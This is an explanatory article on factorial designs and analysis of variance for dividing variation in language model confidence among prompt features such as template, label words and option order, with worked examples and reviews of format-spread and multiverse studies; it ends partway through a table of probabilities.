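# Factorial designs for dividing the variation in language model confidence among features of the prompt

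## What is measured and what is varied

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Researchers measure the model's confidence in an answer by these probabilities, or by a percentage that the model writes out on request. This measure varies with the prompt, even when the changes to the prompt don't affect whether the answer is true. In a factorial design, the experimenter varies several features of the prompt in combination to work out how much each contributes to the variation in confidence.

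ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, includes one about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The first prompt lists the options as (A) flashlights and extra batteries, (B) hats and sunscreen, (C) raincoats and umbrellas, and (D) insect spray and jackets. A second prompt has the same question but reverses the order of the options, so the flashlights move from A to D but are still the correct answer. Suppose that a model gives the flashlights a probability of 0.80 under the first prompt and 0.60 under the second.

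Those two figures are only an illustration, but the question is real. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave it to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with the options in four different orders, and the model chose the flashlights each time. After they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but damages the model, it chose option A in all four orders, and so chose the flashlights only once. They had picked the question using a rule that looked for this kind of failure, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how common the failure is. Their totals are better evidence of that. Across 1,200 questions, the model before rounding changed its answer to 77% under at least one of eight orders. The problem is not confined to tiny models. When Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, shuffled the options once per question, GPT-6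 Luna, a closed commercial model, changed 13% of its answers on average across five benchmarks, although it answered identically when they re-sent the same request.

Both percentages measure how often the answer changed. Neither would reflect a fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.60, because the flashlights would still rank first.

### Reading confidence off a model

For questions with lettered options, confidence is usually calculated from the probabilities of the letter tokens at the point where the answer should come. If the model gives A 0.48, B 0.06, C 0.04 and D 0.02, these add up to only 0.60, because the remaining 0.40 lies on tokens that are not answers, such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by the total renormalises them and gives A 0.80. The total probability on the letters also varies. Khan and colleagues found that it was 79% in the original Qwen3-0.6B and 57% after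 rounding to 4 bits.

It matters whether a study reports raw or renormalised confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and in the worst case one was 0.891 and the other 0.066. A change of template can lower raw confidence just by making the model more likely to start with a word instead of a letter, and renormalising removes this effect.

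Open questions have no option letters whose probabilities can be read. For these, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. Huang and colleagues use a similar method for multiple-choice questions. They show the model one option at a time and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the order of the options cannot affect the reading. This reading can fall while the letter probability stays high. On questions with 20 options, shuffling the options changed 7% of Qwen3-8B's answers where the one-at-a-time reading was close to 1, and more than a third where it was below 0.8. Across that range, the average letter probability of the top answer fell only from 99.5% to 93%.

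The last kind of reading is the confidence a model states in words or numbers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. Other studies ask for a decimal or a percentage. Stated confidence can be measured without token probabilities, which many commercial systems withhold, but the model has to give a rating that researchers can extract from its reply. Under one paraphrased prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a test of film-review sentiment, which leaves almost no confidence data for that prompt.

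These readings are not interchangeable, and even readings of one kind depend on how the experimenter sets them up. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and read the probability of its tokens after different preceding texts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Confidence is therefore a number for one answer to one question under one prompt. No single reading amounts to a credence, which is a degree of belief attributed to the model itself.

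Probabilities are also awkward to add and subtract, since they run out of room at 0 and 1. Many analyses therefore convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For the flashlights:

- 0.80 becomes ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39
- 0.60 becomes ln(0.60/0.40) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

Going from the second prompt to the first adds 0.98 to the log-odds. The same addition raises a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.98. If changing the option order had these effects on two questions, an analysis of raw probabilities would show a gain of 20 points on one and 3 on the other, so the effect would appear to depend on the question, even though it is identical in log-odds. Any finding that prompt effects differ between questions therefore applies to the scale on which the effects were measured.

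Confidences of 0% and 100% convert to infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to move them inward by some chosen amount. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses log-probabilities, which have the same problem at zero, and adds 0.0000001 to every probability before taking the log. A zero then becomes about −16, and a few such values can strongly affect an average.

### The four features

The template is the fixed text around the question: the instruction, field names such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and the punctuation and spacing between them. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, capitalization, spacing and numbering style, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". These features carry no information about the subject of the question. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*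 (2024) reports that adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 ChatGPT predictions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that whether the space before the answer letter was tokenized together with the letter or separately affected benchmark scores more than reshuffling the options did.

Label words are the tokens that stand for the possible answers. An experimenter can have a model judge a statement with "true" and "false", "yes" and "no", or "correct" and "incorrect", or can number the options instead of lettering them. These are meant to be different names for the same answers, so changing them should not change which answer is correct.

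Demonstrations are solved examples placed before the real question to show the model what to do. If the demonstrations are three film reviews, two positive and one negative, the negative one might come last or first. The examples and what they teach about the task are the same in both orders, and none of the reviews is about the film in the question.

The feature in the flashlight example is option order. Experimenters usually vary it by moving the contents of the options while keeping the letters in sequence, as *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) explains. An option that moves from first place to last therefore also goes from A to D, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to vary the letters separately, as a label feature. Reordering doesn't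 change the set of options, and it doesn't change the right answer unless one of the options is something like "all of the above".

Four answer options have 24 possible orders, and few experiments use them all. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses four, chosen so that every option appears once in every position. This balances position but not, for example, which option comes right after which. Huang and colleagues averaged over a full set of such rotations and still saw 11.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers change when they shuffled the starting order, compared with 22.8% without averaging.

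### Whether two prompts pose the same question

All of this assumes that the prompts are equivalent, which is easier to accept for changes in punctuation than for changes in wording. The paraphrase "Which items would you need in a blackout?" is close to the ARC question, but it drops "at home" and is about what you would need rather than which of four items would be most useful. If confidence is lower for the paraphrase, the model may be responding appropriately to a slightly different question.

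Label words have the same weakness. "Correct" and "true" differ in meaning, since the best of four answers may not be strictly true, and a true statement may be the wrong answer to the question. If a model gives "correct" a higher probability than "true", the probabilities alone don't show whether this reflects the difference in meaning or just how often the model saw each word in that position during training.

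Researchers deal with this mostly by restricting which variants they include. Sclar and colleagues count two formats as equivalent only if they have the same structure and descriptive words. To guarantee equivalence, they allow changes in capitalization but not synonyms. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is less strict about wording but requires variants to share the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

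An experiment by Karmakar and Chatterjee shows why the last three conditions are needed. One of their five prompt variants asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the scoring program still read only the first character of the reply. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.71–0.90, depending on the model, to 0.10–0.20. The researchers recovered 94% of the loss by extracting the final answers properly from the same replies, so the scoring had caused nearly all of it. They rightly left this variant out when they computed spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over equivalent prompts.

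A study that varies only colons and capital letters ensures that its prompts are equivalent, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording, which people who write prompts also vary.

### Items, cells and crossing

An item is one question or statement that the experimenter puts to the model under many prompts. A feature is what varies, such as option order, and its levels are the values it takes, such as original and reversed. A cell is one combination: this item, in this template, with these label words, this demonstration order and this option order. (Some authors use the word for a larger unit. A cell in Karmakar and Chatterjee is a whole dataset of 500 examples under one prompt.)

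A crossed design combines every level of each feature with every level of the others and tests every item under all the combinations. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses such a design, with severity ratings as the outcome instead of confidence. It crosses persons, models, templates, formats and views of the data. These five factors can act alone or in any combination, which gives 31 separate effects.

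A nested design gives each item its own variants. If an experimenter has five paraphrases written separately for every question, paraphrase 3 of the flashlight question is unrelated to paraphrase 3 of the next one. The experimenter can measure how much confidence varies within each question, but not whether it moves together across questions, because no change in wording is common to them all. An analyst can also lose this information from a crossed dataset by computing only how far each item's readings scatter around that item's own average.

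Replicates are repeated readings within one cell. They show how much the outcome varies when the experimenter changes nothing. A design with a single reading per cell, such as the depression study, cannot separate that variation from the most specific interaction, which is an item's peculiar response to one exact combination of features. Token probabilities need no replicates if the model returns the same number every time. Replicates matter a great deal for stated percentages, which usually come from random sampling.

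The choice of replicates depends on the research question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* examines whether a model's knowledge of a fact varies with the task, and treats paraphrases of the prompt as replicates within each pairing of fact and task. Variation in wording is noise for that purpose, whereas a study of prompt effects sets out to measure it.

### One change at a time

The cheapest way to study prompt features is to start from one baseline prompt and change a single thing, then go back and change another. Here is the flashlight question under two templates and two option orders, again with illustrative numbers, as log-odds with the probability in brackets:

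| | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 1.39 (0.80) | 0.41 (0.60) |
| "ANSWER -" | 1.10 (0.75) | not run |

The new template lowers the log-odds by 0.29, and the new order lowers them by 0.98. If the two effects simply add, the log-odds in the empty cell should be 0.12, a probability of 0.53, but three readings aren't enough to test this. If the probability in the empty cell is 0.60, the template makes no difference once the options are reversed. If it is 0.25, reversing the options lowers the log-odds by 2.20 under the second template, more than twice the drop under the first. Both possibilities fit the three readings. More items or replicates in the three measured cells would make those readings more precise but would give no information about the empty one.

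An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing several features together and the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures interactions this way, but for code quality rather than confidence. With three features at three levels each, it needs 27 prompts, whereas changing one feature at a time would need seven. Its "main effects" are the changes from the baseline when one feature is varied and everything else is held fixed. In a crossed design, the term usually means the average change over all items and all levels of the other features. The two definitions agree when there are no interactions, which a one-at-a-time study has to assume.

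Changing several things together without crossing them causes a different problem, because their effects can't be separated. Kim and Kang's two contexts, with means of 0.149 and 0.732, differed in the instruction, in the word before the answer and in whether the model had produced the answer there, so the comparison alone could not show which difference caused the rise. They then crossed four versions of the instruction with two of the marker words to find out which mattered.

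Once an experimenter has filled every cell for every item, the flashlight question is one row among hundreds, and the experimenter can compare its drop from 0.80 to 0.60 with the changes on other questions. Reversing the options may lower confidence by a similar amount on nearly all questions, which would be a shared direction. Or it may lower confidence on some questions and raise it on others, in a way that is specific to each item and recurs whenever that order is used. Some of the change will fit neither pattern. A factorial design estimates how much of the change is of each kind.

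## Format spread and multiverse analysis

FormatSpread and multiverse analysis can measure how much results vary without identifying which choices caused the variation. FormatSpread, which Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for the prompt formats with the highest and lowest scores and reports the gap, or spread, between them. Multiverse analysis, which comes from psychology, repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Most published uses of either method examine accuracy or a statistical conclusion rather than confidence.

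### A grammar for prompt formats

Sclar and colleagues generated formats with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from interchangeable parts. A field such as "Passage: …" consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and the space after it) and a slot for the text. A casing rule can turn the descriptor into "PASSAGE" or "passage". A "space" joins one field to the next and can be a comma, a line break or a pair of vertical bars. Lists of options also need an enumerator, which combines a numbering style (A, 1 or I) with a wrapper, as in "(A)" or "[A]". A second spacing feature controls the gap between a word like "Option" and its number.

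The grammar requires equivalent formats to share their structure and descriptors. It also rules out combinations that few people would write, such as a line break after "Input:" when "Output:" follows the input on the same line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction and the answers in the demonstrations change to match. Sclar and colleagues kept the same demonstrations in the same order for each task, so variation in demonstration order does not contribute to their results.

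### Searching for the best and worst format

With 320 formats and 1,000 test examples, measuring the spread exactly would take 320,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread saves most of these by treating the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine that pays best without wasting much money on the others. The program uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. It gives every format the same starting distribution over possible accuracies, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that is 0.60, the starting distribution is Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5/12.5.
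2. It draws one random value from each format's distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs that format on a small batch of new examples, then adds the number of right answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second. After 15 right answers out of 20, Beta(7.5, 5) becomes Beta(22.5, 10), and the mean rises to 0.69.
4. It repeats the draw and the batch until it has used half its budget.
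5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, picking the lowest draw each time and starting from the counts it already has.

A format that the program has barely tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets another batch. A format that has done badly over several batches is seldom chosen again. With a budget of 51,200 runs over 320 formats, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points for dividing the runs equally and 11 for a rival bandit method. However, formats with middling scores get few runs, so the search records give poor estimates of the effect of a colon or a capital letter.

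Sclar and colleagues first tried 10 random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations, and the maximum was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B (rounded to 4 bits) had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6.

These models and their numbers are long out of date, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites work from 2026 in which changes that preserved meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

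Which format worked better depended on the model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, not much better than chance. The choice of format could also change how models compared. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points under a different format.

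### Looking at features separately

Sclar and colleagues also examined whether individual features could predict accuracy. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, using 500 random formats and 250 examples per format. For each feature, they grouped the formats by its value (such as a colon or a dash) and compared the groups' accuracy distributions. They called two values weakly different if the middle halves of their distributions did not overlap, and strongly different if the boxplot whiskers, which extend up to one and a half box lengths beyond the middle half, did not overlap either.

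| Feature | Median spread in accuracy (points) | Weak difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 13.2 | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering style | 17.3 | 45% | 10% |
| Space between fields | 14.4 | 29% | 1% |
| Casing | 18.8 | 3% | 0% |
| Wrapper | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Spacing before the number | 23.8 | 0% | 0% |

Sclar and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of tasks, but 1% of 31 tasks is less than one task, so at least that entry must measure something else.

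Separators had the most reliable effect, with strong differences in 22% of tasks. Casing and the spacing before the number produced no strong differences, yet they have the two largest median spreads in the table. This may be because their effects depend on the rest of the format. If capitals raise accuracy with a colon separator but lower it with a dash, prompts with and without capitals can look alike when separators are pooled.

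But the test would also miss a consistent effect if it was small. Across the 500 formats, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the distributions were normal, their middle halves would overlap unless their averages differed by more than 5 points. If capitals lowered accuracy by 3 points in every format, the test would miss the effect, even though each of the four casing rules would have about 125 formats, enough to estimate the difference between two averages to within about a point. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that casing has no main effect.

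Another of their experiments bears on interactions more directly. They made two successive small changes to a format and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. They did this for 300 triples of formats on each of 24 tasks. Accuracy moved in the same direction both times in 32.4% of triples on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Randomly ordering three different accuracies would give 33.3%, because one of the six possible orders rises throughout and one falls throughout.

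If the effects of different features simply added up, the figure should be higher. Two unrelated changes, each as likely to help as to hurt, would go in the same direction half the time. Two changes to the same feature, such as trying three separators in a row, would do so a third of the time, so a mixture of triples would fall between a third and a half. You would expect this result if the effect of each change depended heavily on the rest of the format.

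But we would expect the same result from noise. An accuracy based on 250 examples has a standard error of up to 3 points, and under the scoring rule used for the triples, 76% of single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points. When the noise is about as large as the effects, the three accuracies come out in nearly random order whether or not the features interact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for interactions, though it does support Sclar and colleagues' practical conclusion that improving a format one step at a time is unlikely to lead to the best one.

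### The limits of spread

Spread grows with the number of formats, because adding a format can raise the maximum or lower the minimum but can never bring them closer together. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks.

*Hidden Measurement Error* gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a developer tries *K* configurations and reports only the best. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best one is expected to exceed the average by σ times the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. For *K* = 10 that maximum is 1.54. The worst score is expected to be equally far below the average, so the expected spread is 3.08σ. With σ at 4 points, this gives:

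- 12 points for 10 formats
- 15 points for 20 formats
- 24 points for 500 formats

The model is equally sensitive in all three cases. A spread means little without the number of formats tried, and spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats aren't directly comparable. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, because trying more formats makes the estimate more precise without systematically increasing it.

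Spread also depends only on the best and worst formats. If nine formats score 80% and one scores 60%, the spread is 20 points, the same as if five score 80% and five score 60%. Someone who picks a format at random has a 10% chance of getting one that scores 60% in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. The standard deviation reflects this difference, since it is 6 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Because the best and worst formats usually differ in several features at once, comparing them doesn't show which feature was responsible.

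A more serious limitation for studying confidence is that spread compares averages over questions. Suppose a new template lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.60 on half the questions and raises it from 0.60 to 0.80 on the other half, while the right answer still ranks first on every question. Accuracy and average confidence are the same under both templates, so the spread in each is zero, even though confidence has changed by 20 percentage points on every question.

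Scoring each item separately avoids part of this problem, because it detects changes of answer that cancel out in the average. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, used the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. If a model picks the flashlights under three prompts and the raincoats under a fourth, the score for that question is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. They altered the input text, not the format, but the calculation would be the same for formats. The score is still zero for the earlier example, because no answer changed there.

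### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the models conventionally, taking the option with the highest log-likelihood as the answer. Confidence calculated from letter probabilities also relies on the likelihoods a model assigns to the options. They then let the models write out their replies and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

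On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions than ARC-Easy, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 values with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.) The four open models also kept nearly the same ranking from template to template with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the conventional rule.

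The results of Sclar and colleagues partly support this argument. Their median spread of 7.5 points comes from ranking the valid options by probability. When they required the reply to begin with the expected answer, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Under this stricter rule, accuracy closely followed the share of replies that began with any valid option, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96. Many replies therefore failed because they did not answer in the required form.

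In one of their published examples, the effect of a format change reverses with the scoring rule. In a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when they ranked the options, but lowered it from 61% to 33% when they matched the beginning of the reply.

Ranking always produces a valid option, so badly formed replies can't explain the 7.5 points. But ranking can still fail if it compares the letters' probabilities at the wrong point in the reply. One of the templates that Hua and colleagues used includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, while another just ends with "Response:". A model that follows the first instruction will begin with "I", and the probabilities of the letters at that point may have little to do with the answer it is about to give. This could be why Gemma-2's lowest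 accuracy was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A researcher who read confidence at the same point would find a large effect of the template, but most of that effect might disappear if they read confidence where the letter belongs.

The age of the models doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same family as the models in the earlier experiments, and using the judge reduced its standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. A standard deviation of 1.8 points still implies a spread of about 6 points over 12 templates. Their test also differed from the earlier experiment, which used the LLaMA-2 models without chat training and gave them demonstrations.

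Correctness on individual questions also varied across templates, even though the averages were stable. Human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present these numbers as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is hard to accept for GPQA-Diamond, where the template changed whether the model was right on 24 of the 50 questions.

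The reply explains many of the largest spreads in accuracy but settles little about confidence. The judge scores only the final answer, so it would mark the flashlights answer correct whether the model's confidence was 0.80 or 0.60. The multiple-choice templates also kept the options in a fixed order, so the experiment didn't test the effects of reordering them.

### From one analysis to all of them

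In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis for data collected from people. They noted that researchers make many arbitrary decisions when preparing data and usually report the result of only one set of decisions. A multiverse analysis reports the results of all reasonable sets and is meant to show how robust a finding is and help identify the choices on which it depends.

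Their example was a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of 275 women found this interaction with a *p* value of 0.012. (A *p* value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, and whether to leave out women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

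Steegen et al. listed the alternatives for each decision: five definitions of the fertile days, two ways of predicting the next period, three definitions of being single, three rules about irregular cycles and two about uncertain dates. This makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They removed 60 inconsistent ones, such as those that excluded women based on their reported cycle length but used a computed length to predict the next period. Of the remaining 120 analyses, 7 (6%) gave a significant result. This is close to the 5% expected if there were no effect, although the analyses share most of their data, so they aren't 120 separate tests.

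The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which choices are in the set. If the set is too narrow, a finding can look more robust than it is, and including unreasonable options can make any finding look fragile. Where possible, Steegen et al. took their alternatives from other papers by the original researchers, who would therefore have little reason to object to them. They acknowledge that their multiverse is only part of a larger one. Short et al. (2026) note in a guide to the method that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis, so theory often doesn't help to narrow the set.

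Steegen et al. showed their results as histograms of *p* values. Another common display is the specification curve, which plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. In a study of prompts, each point could be the average confidence under one combination of template, label words and option order. If all the marks for one template were at the right-hand end, a reader would see that the template goes with high confidence. Patterns that involve two or three features together are much harder to see, and the curve doesn't measure how much each feature contributes.

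### A multiverse of language models

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to social scientists' use of language models to label texts. For example, a researcher might have a model classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, along with 2,361 such hypotheses. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task and compared the conclusion from each set of labels with the one from human labels. To keep the configurations plausible, they took models and prompts from earlier studies where they could, wrote other prompts from the original annotator instructions, and added paraphrases until each task had at least five prompts.

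Even the strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. A wrong conclusion could be a difference that the human labels didn't support, a missed difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. The 31% figure is the average risk for someone who picks a reasonable configuration at random, with equal weight on hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and those where they didn't.

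The risk is much greater if a researcher searches for a particular result. For 94% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration produced one. This figure has the same weakness as spread: it tends to grow as configurations are added, because each one is another chance to find an exception. The 31% is an average, so it doesn't have this tendency.

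The outcome in this study is whether a result is statistically significant, which can exaggerate small changes. If the *p* value from the human labels is 0.049, relabelling a few texts may change the conclusion. Error rates were close to 70% for hypotheses near the threshold. The 31% therefore can't be translated into a typical change in the labels, let alone in the model's confidence.

This approach covers more kinds of choices than FormatSpread and uses all the results instead of only the two extremes. But the error rate alone doesn't show where the errors come from, so Baumann and colleagues ran a separate regression. In it, the characteristics of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variance, the model's performance for 8% and the choice of prompt for less than 1%.

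The last figure needs careful interpretation because each of the 37 tasks had its own prompts, so the analysis could compare only general properties of prompts across tasks. A paraphrase that increased errors for one hypothesis and reduced them for another could matter a great deal to both researchers and still contribute almost nothing on average.

A small example shows why a set of results is not enough to identify causes. Here are three imaginary models' confidence in the flashlights, under two templates and two option orders:

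| Template | Option order | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Answer:" | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "ANSWER -" | Original | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "ANSWER -" | Reversed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Each model has two readings of 0.80 and two of 0.60, so the spread, the standard deviation and the histogram are identical for all three. The template accounts for all the variation in Model 1, and the option order accounts for all of it in Model 2. In Model 3, neither feature makes any difference on average, but reversing the options lowers confidence by 20 points under one template and raises it by 20 points under the other. The four readings are enough to distinguish the models if the analyst records which prompt produced each one and compares the averages.

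## Main effects, interactions and the remainder in a worked design

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, is a systematic way to compare such averages. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s for agricultural trials, where a crop's yield might depend on the fertilizer, the variety and the plot of land. In a study of prompts, the items take the place of the plots. ANOVA represents each reading as a sum of effects and divides the variation in the readings among those effects.

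The arithmetic is simplest for a balanced design, in which every cell has the same number of readings. The example below crosses three items with two templates (T+ and T−) and two option orders, with the correct option either first (O+) or last (O−). Each of the twelve cells has one reading, the log-odds of the correct option. All the numbers are invented.

| | T+O+ | T+O− | T−O+ | T−O− | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
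| Item 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Item 2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Item 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

### Writing each reading as a sum

For item *i*, template *t* and order *o*, the equation is:

log-odds(*i*, *t*, *o*) = *μ* + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + *c*(*o*) + *ab*(*i*, *t*) + *ac*(*i*, *o*) + *bc*(*t*, *o*) + *abc*(*i*, *t*, *o*)

Here *μ* is the overall mean, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the main effects of item, template and order. The terms with two or three letters are interactions. Each is a single quantity, so *ab* doesn't mean *a* times *b*.

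As it stands, the equation has many solutions. You could add 5 to *μ* and subtract 5 from every item effect without changing any of the predictions. ANOVA prevents this by requiring the three item effects to sum to zero, and likewise the two template effects and the two order effects. An interaction must sum to zero along each of its features. For example, the item-by-order terms must sum to zero across the items for each order and across the orders for each item. These constraints reduce the 36 terms in the equation to 12 free numbers. There are also 12 readings, so exactly one solution fits them all.

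The solution comes from taking averages:

- **Mean.** The twelve readings average 1.0.
- **Items.** The item means are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, so the item effects are +1, 0 and −1.
- **Order.** The readings average 1.6 with the correct option first and 0.4 with it last. The difference is 1.2, so the effects are +0.6 and −0.6.
- **Template.** The averages are 1.2 for T+ and 0.8 for T−. The difference is 0.4, so the effects are +0.2 and −0.2.
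- **Item by order.** Putting the correct option first adds 1.2 for item 1, 2.2 for item 2 and 0.2 for item 3. Item 1 matches the average. Item 2 is 1.0 above it and item 3 is 1.0 below, which gives interaction terms of ±0.5 for each of them.
- **Item by template.** T+ adds 0.4 on average for every item, so all these terms are zero.
- **Template by order.** The order difference is 1.4 under T+ and 1.0 under T−, which gives terms of ±0.1.

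The three-way term is what remains of the reading after these effects are subtracted. For item 1 under T+O+, the effects sum to 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 2.9. The reading is 3.2, so the three-way term is 0.3. With one reading per cell, this term also has to serve as the residual.

### Variance shares

To find an effect's sum of squares, the analyst squares its value in each cell and adds the squares. The order effect is 0.6 or −0.6 in all twelve cells, so its sum of squares is 12 × 0.36 = 4.32. The item-by-order interaction is 0.5 or −0.5 in eight cells and zero in the other four, so its sum of squares is 8 × 0.25 = 2.00.

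| Effect | Sum of squares | Share of the total | Share within items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 8.00 | 52% | – |
| Order | 4.32 | 28% | 58% |
| Item by order | 2.00 | 13% | 27% |
| Item by template by order | 0.56 | 4% | 7% |
| Template | 0.48 | 3% | 6% |
| Template by order | 0.12 | 1% | 2% |
| Item by template | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The sums of squares add up to 15.48, the same total you get by squaring each reading's distance from the overall mean and adding the results. The two totals match because the effects in a balanced design are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two of them together cell by cell, the products sum to zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, derives a similar split for a table of models and questions.

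Eta-squared is an effect's sum of squares divided by the total, so it is a share of the variance, and its value depends on which total the analyst uses. Order accounts for 28% of all the variation, but more than half of the total comes from some questions being easier than others. Leaving out this item effect reduces the total sum of squares to 7.48, which gives a variance of 0.623 when divided by the twelve cells. Order accounts for 58% of this within-item variance, which is the more useful figure for explaining why confidence in the same answer changes.

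Many statistics programs also report partial eta-squared, which divides an effect's sum of squares by itself plus the residual. With the three-way term as the residual, partial eta-squared is 4.32/4.88 = 89% for order and 0.48/1.04 = 46% for the template. These percentages aren't parts of one whole, so they can't be added up. A reader who mistook the 46% for a share of the total variation would overestimate the template's share about sevenfold.

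A variance share also doesn't measure how large the changes are. If every reading moved to a tenth of its distance from the overall mean, the prompt would hardly matter, but the shares would be identical. It therefore helps to report the size of the variation too, which here is a within-item standard deviation of 0.79 in log-odds. Squaring also exaggerates the differences between effects. The order difference is three times the template difference, but its share is nine times as large.

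The shares describe only these three items and two templates. Judging whether the order difference is larger than chance would produce requires a significance test, and extending the result to untried templates requires a different calculation.

### The same readings as probabilities

Converting the twelve readings to probabilities gives:

| | T+O+ | T+O− | T−O+ | T−O− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
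| Item 2 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Item 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

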